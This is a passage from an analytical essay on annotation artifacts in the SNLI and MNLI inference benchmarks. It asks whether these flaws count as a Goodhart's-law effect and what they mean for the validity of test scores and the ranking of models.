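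Dataset builders who filter out easy items are the last group and the clearest case of Goodhart's law. When a model fails to guess an answer from part of the input, its failure is fair evidence that the item contains no easy clue. But once a builder keeps only the items on which one model fails, as with Ovcharov's filtered legal questions, the failures are mostly evidence that those items mislead that model.

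### What word counts can establish

Gururangan and colleagues found the clues in the wording by counting words. For example, "because" is one of the five words most typical of neutral hypotheses in MNLI, and it appears in 4.1 percent of the neutral training hypotheses. Counting words requires no model, and training a model on a dataset doesn't change it, so anyone counting the words in SNLI when Bowman and colleagues released it in 2015 would have got the same numbers as today.

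This settles when the clues arose. If the flaw is simply that the labels can be predicted from the wording, it existed before any model was optimized. But some would call a test flawed only when its scores mislead. Word counts alone are not enough to show that a flaw of this kind was there from the start, and there are two serious objections to claiming that it was.

Annotation artifacts help only a test-taker who has learned them. Someone reading an SNLI premise and hypothesis for the first time doesn't know that hypotheses mentioning sleep are usually labeled contradiction, and has no reason to rely on that pattern when they can read the premise. People's scores may therefore be a reasonable measure of everyday inference.

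Word overlap is a shortcut that predicts entailment well in MNLI and badly in HANS. This looks like the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in designing artificial agents, describes that variant as optimization pushing "outside the range where the correlation exists". Manheim and Garrabrant also count failed prediction on unfamiliar data as a form of it.

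But on HANS, the network's rule fails as a guide to entailment. Whether the MNLI score is a good guide to the network's ability is a separate question, though the HANS result bears on it. Optimization also didn't push anything out of range, since training kept the network within MNLI and McCoy and colleagues wrote the different kind of sentences found in HANS. The extremal variant fits better if the range is one of test-takers. Among people, a high score goes with understanding, but a network trained on half a million of the writers' sentences is far outside that group.

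### Valid for whom?

Both objections therefore come down to who takes the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe two views of validity on which this matters differently. On one, validity belongs to the test itself, which either does or doesn't measure the ability. On the other, which they adopt, it belongs to the conclusion that somebody draws from the scores:

scores of a set of models + assumptions → conclusion

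Any conclusion from SNLI scores assumes that the test-taker hasn't learned the question writers' habits. Every network trained on SNLI has learned them and most people haven't, so the same 10,000 questions can support a conclusion about people but not about those networks.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses a standard model from psychology that makes the point more exact. It treats each observed score as a weighted sum of hidden abilities plus an error. The weights belong to the test, and the abilities belong to the test-taker. Kearns applies such models to large collections of test results, but a version for SNLI alone might be:

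score = w₁ × inference + w₂ × familiarity with the clues + error

The workers fixed *w₂* when they wrote their sentences. Familiarity is close to zero for a newcomer and rises with training on the labelled pairs. The clues add the product of *w₂* and familiarity to a score, so they add nothing if either is zero. If *w₂* is 10 points for full familiarity, a newcomer gains almost nothing from the clues and a fully trained network gains 10 points on the same test. A real score is not a simple sum like this, since a clue adds nothing on an item that the system would have got right anyway.

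On this account, the workers created the weakness and training exposed it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about catastrophic risks from AI, similarly says that more effective optimization may "expose weaknesses in a specification or evaluation", and that an error that looks small on tested examples can be much larger for whatever optimization arrives at. In SNLI, the error was small for the people who checked the labels, and nobody had yet examined how large it would be for a trained network.

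The flaw depends on who takes the test, but only up to a point, because Bowman and colleagues built SNLI for neural networks to train on, not for people. Raji and colleagues trace this format, with public training data and a shared test, to American speech and translation research in the 1980s. Systems that enter such a competition are supposed to learn whatever the training data can teach them, so for them the score was misleading from the start.

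Large language models prompted with an instruction are less predictable. Their training text may include SNLI, and developers don't always know whether it does. Kearns doubts that such models form a stable population the way human test-takers do. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, the models change quickly, and their size accounts for much of their performance. If Kearns is right, researchers have to collect new evidence that a test is valid for each generation of models.

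### Did higher-scoring models depend more on the clues?

If competition made the tests less valid, more of the better-scoring systems' success should come from the clues. Their gains should appear mainly on the Easy examples, which fastText got right from the hypothesis alone. Their scores should stay flat or fall on the Hard examples, where the clues fastText learned point to the wrong label. Gururangan and colleagues' scores for DAM and DIIN, the weakest and strongest of their three systems, allow a rough test. The last column gives the share of DAM's errors that DIIN avoids.

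| Test set | Subset | DAM | DIIN | Points gained | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Easy | 92.4 | 93.4 | 1.0 | 13% |
| SNLI | Hard | 69.4 | 72.7 | 3.3 | 11% |
| MNLI matched | Easy | 85.3 | 87.6 | 2.3 | 16% |
| MNLI matched | Hard | 55.8 | 64.1 | 8.3 | 19% |
| MNLI mismatched | Easy | 85.7 | 86.8 | 1.1 | 8% |
| MNLI mismatched | Hard | 56.2 | 64.4 | 8.2 | 19% |

DIIN gained more points on Hard than on Easy in all three test sets. Weighting each gain by the size of its subset shows where the overall improvement on SNLI came from:

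0.67 × 1.0 + 0.33 × 3.3 = 0.7 + 1.1 = 1.8

About 60 percent of DIIN's lead over DAM on SNLI came from the third of the examples that fastText misclassified when given only the hypothesis. On MNLI's matched set, the corresponding share was about 75 percent.

The scores do not show that DIIN relied less on the clues than DAM did. DAM had far more errors left to correct on the Hard examples, and DIIN reduced errors by about the same proportion on Hard and Easy in both SNLI and MNLI's matched set. This is consistent with a system that was better overall but used the clues about as much as DAM. Only the results on the mismatched set hint that DIIN relied less on the clues, because the proportion of errors it avoided there was more than twice as large on Hard as on Easy.

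The pattern continued with RoBERTa. According to Nie and colleagues, it reached 84.7 percent accuracy on SNLI's Hard subset in 2019 and 92.6 percent on the whole test, which implies roughly 96.5 percent on Easy. It made about 44 percent fewer errors than DIIN on Hard and 47 percent fewer on Easy. The accuracy gap between the two subsets shrank from 23 points for DAM to about 12 for RoBERTa.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions can describe this result if we take the Hard score as a rough stand-in for the goal. They call Goodhart's law strong if optimizing the measure drives the goal down to its minimum, weak if the goal gets stuck below its maximum, and benign if the measure becomes less and less informative while the goal still rises. The Hard scores show no sign of a strong or weak effect so far. A benign effect is possible, since the 100 copies of BERT had almost the same MNLI score but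 very different HANS scores. But that effect would also go back to how MNLI was written, because the dataset contains hardly any pairs on which the overlap shortcut fails.

This test compares a handful of designs rather than one design under increasing optimization pressure. All the networks had finished training on SNLI or MNLI before anyone measured them, so the table is evidence about the effect of researchers choosing between designs but not about the effect of training. A better test would compare the automatic scores of successive systems with human judgments, as Schuff and colleagues did. For NLI, it would need an independent measure of inference that none of the systems had trained on.

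### What the answer changes in practice

Like the measures against leaked questions, the remedies for tests weakened by repeated competition would have left the clues in place. Those remedies are to keep test answers secret, limit how often researchers can submit their systems, and replace tests from time to time. MNLI's test labels were already private.

Because the flaw dates from the writing of the examples, a dataset's makers should check for it before release. Counting words takes minutes, and they can train a hypothesis-only classifier as soon as they have collected the sentences, while there is still time to change the instructions. The check should match how the dataset will be used, so it should include a trained baseline if researchers are going to train systems on the data. The writers' habits matter less if researchers will only test prompted models and nobody will train on the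 set.

The two explanations also differ on which old results to distrust. Under Goodhart's law, scores become less reliable over time. On SNLI, the reverse is closer to the truth. The best system in Bowman and colleagues' 2015 paper scored 78.2 percent, only about six points more than RoBERTa later scored without the premises. With both sentences, RoBERTa scored 21 points higher than it did without the premises. Some of the early system's correct answers must have depended on the premise, but its score alone is weak evidence of how many.

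Flaws in a benchmark affect comparisons between systems less than absolute scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores can't stand for accuracy on image classification in general, but that the rankings are good evidence of progress. The Easy and Hard figures give some support for the same distinction in NLI. DAM, ESIM and DIIN come in the same order on the Hard subset as on the full test, in SNLI and in both MNLI sets. After the discovery of the clues, it is still reasonable to claim that DIIN was better than DAM, but not that DIIN, at 86.5 percent, was within three points of a human annotator at drawing inferences.
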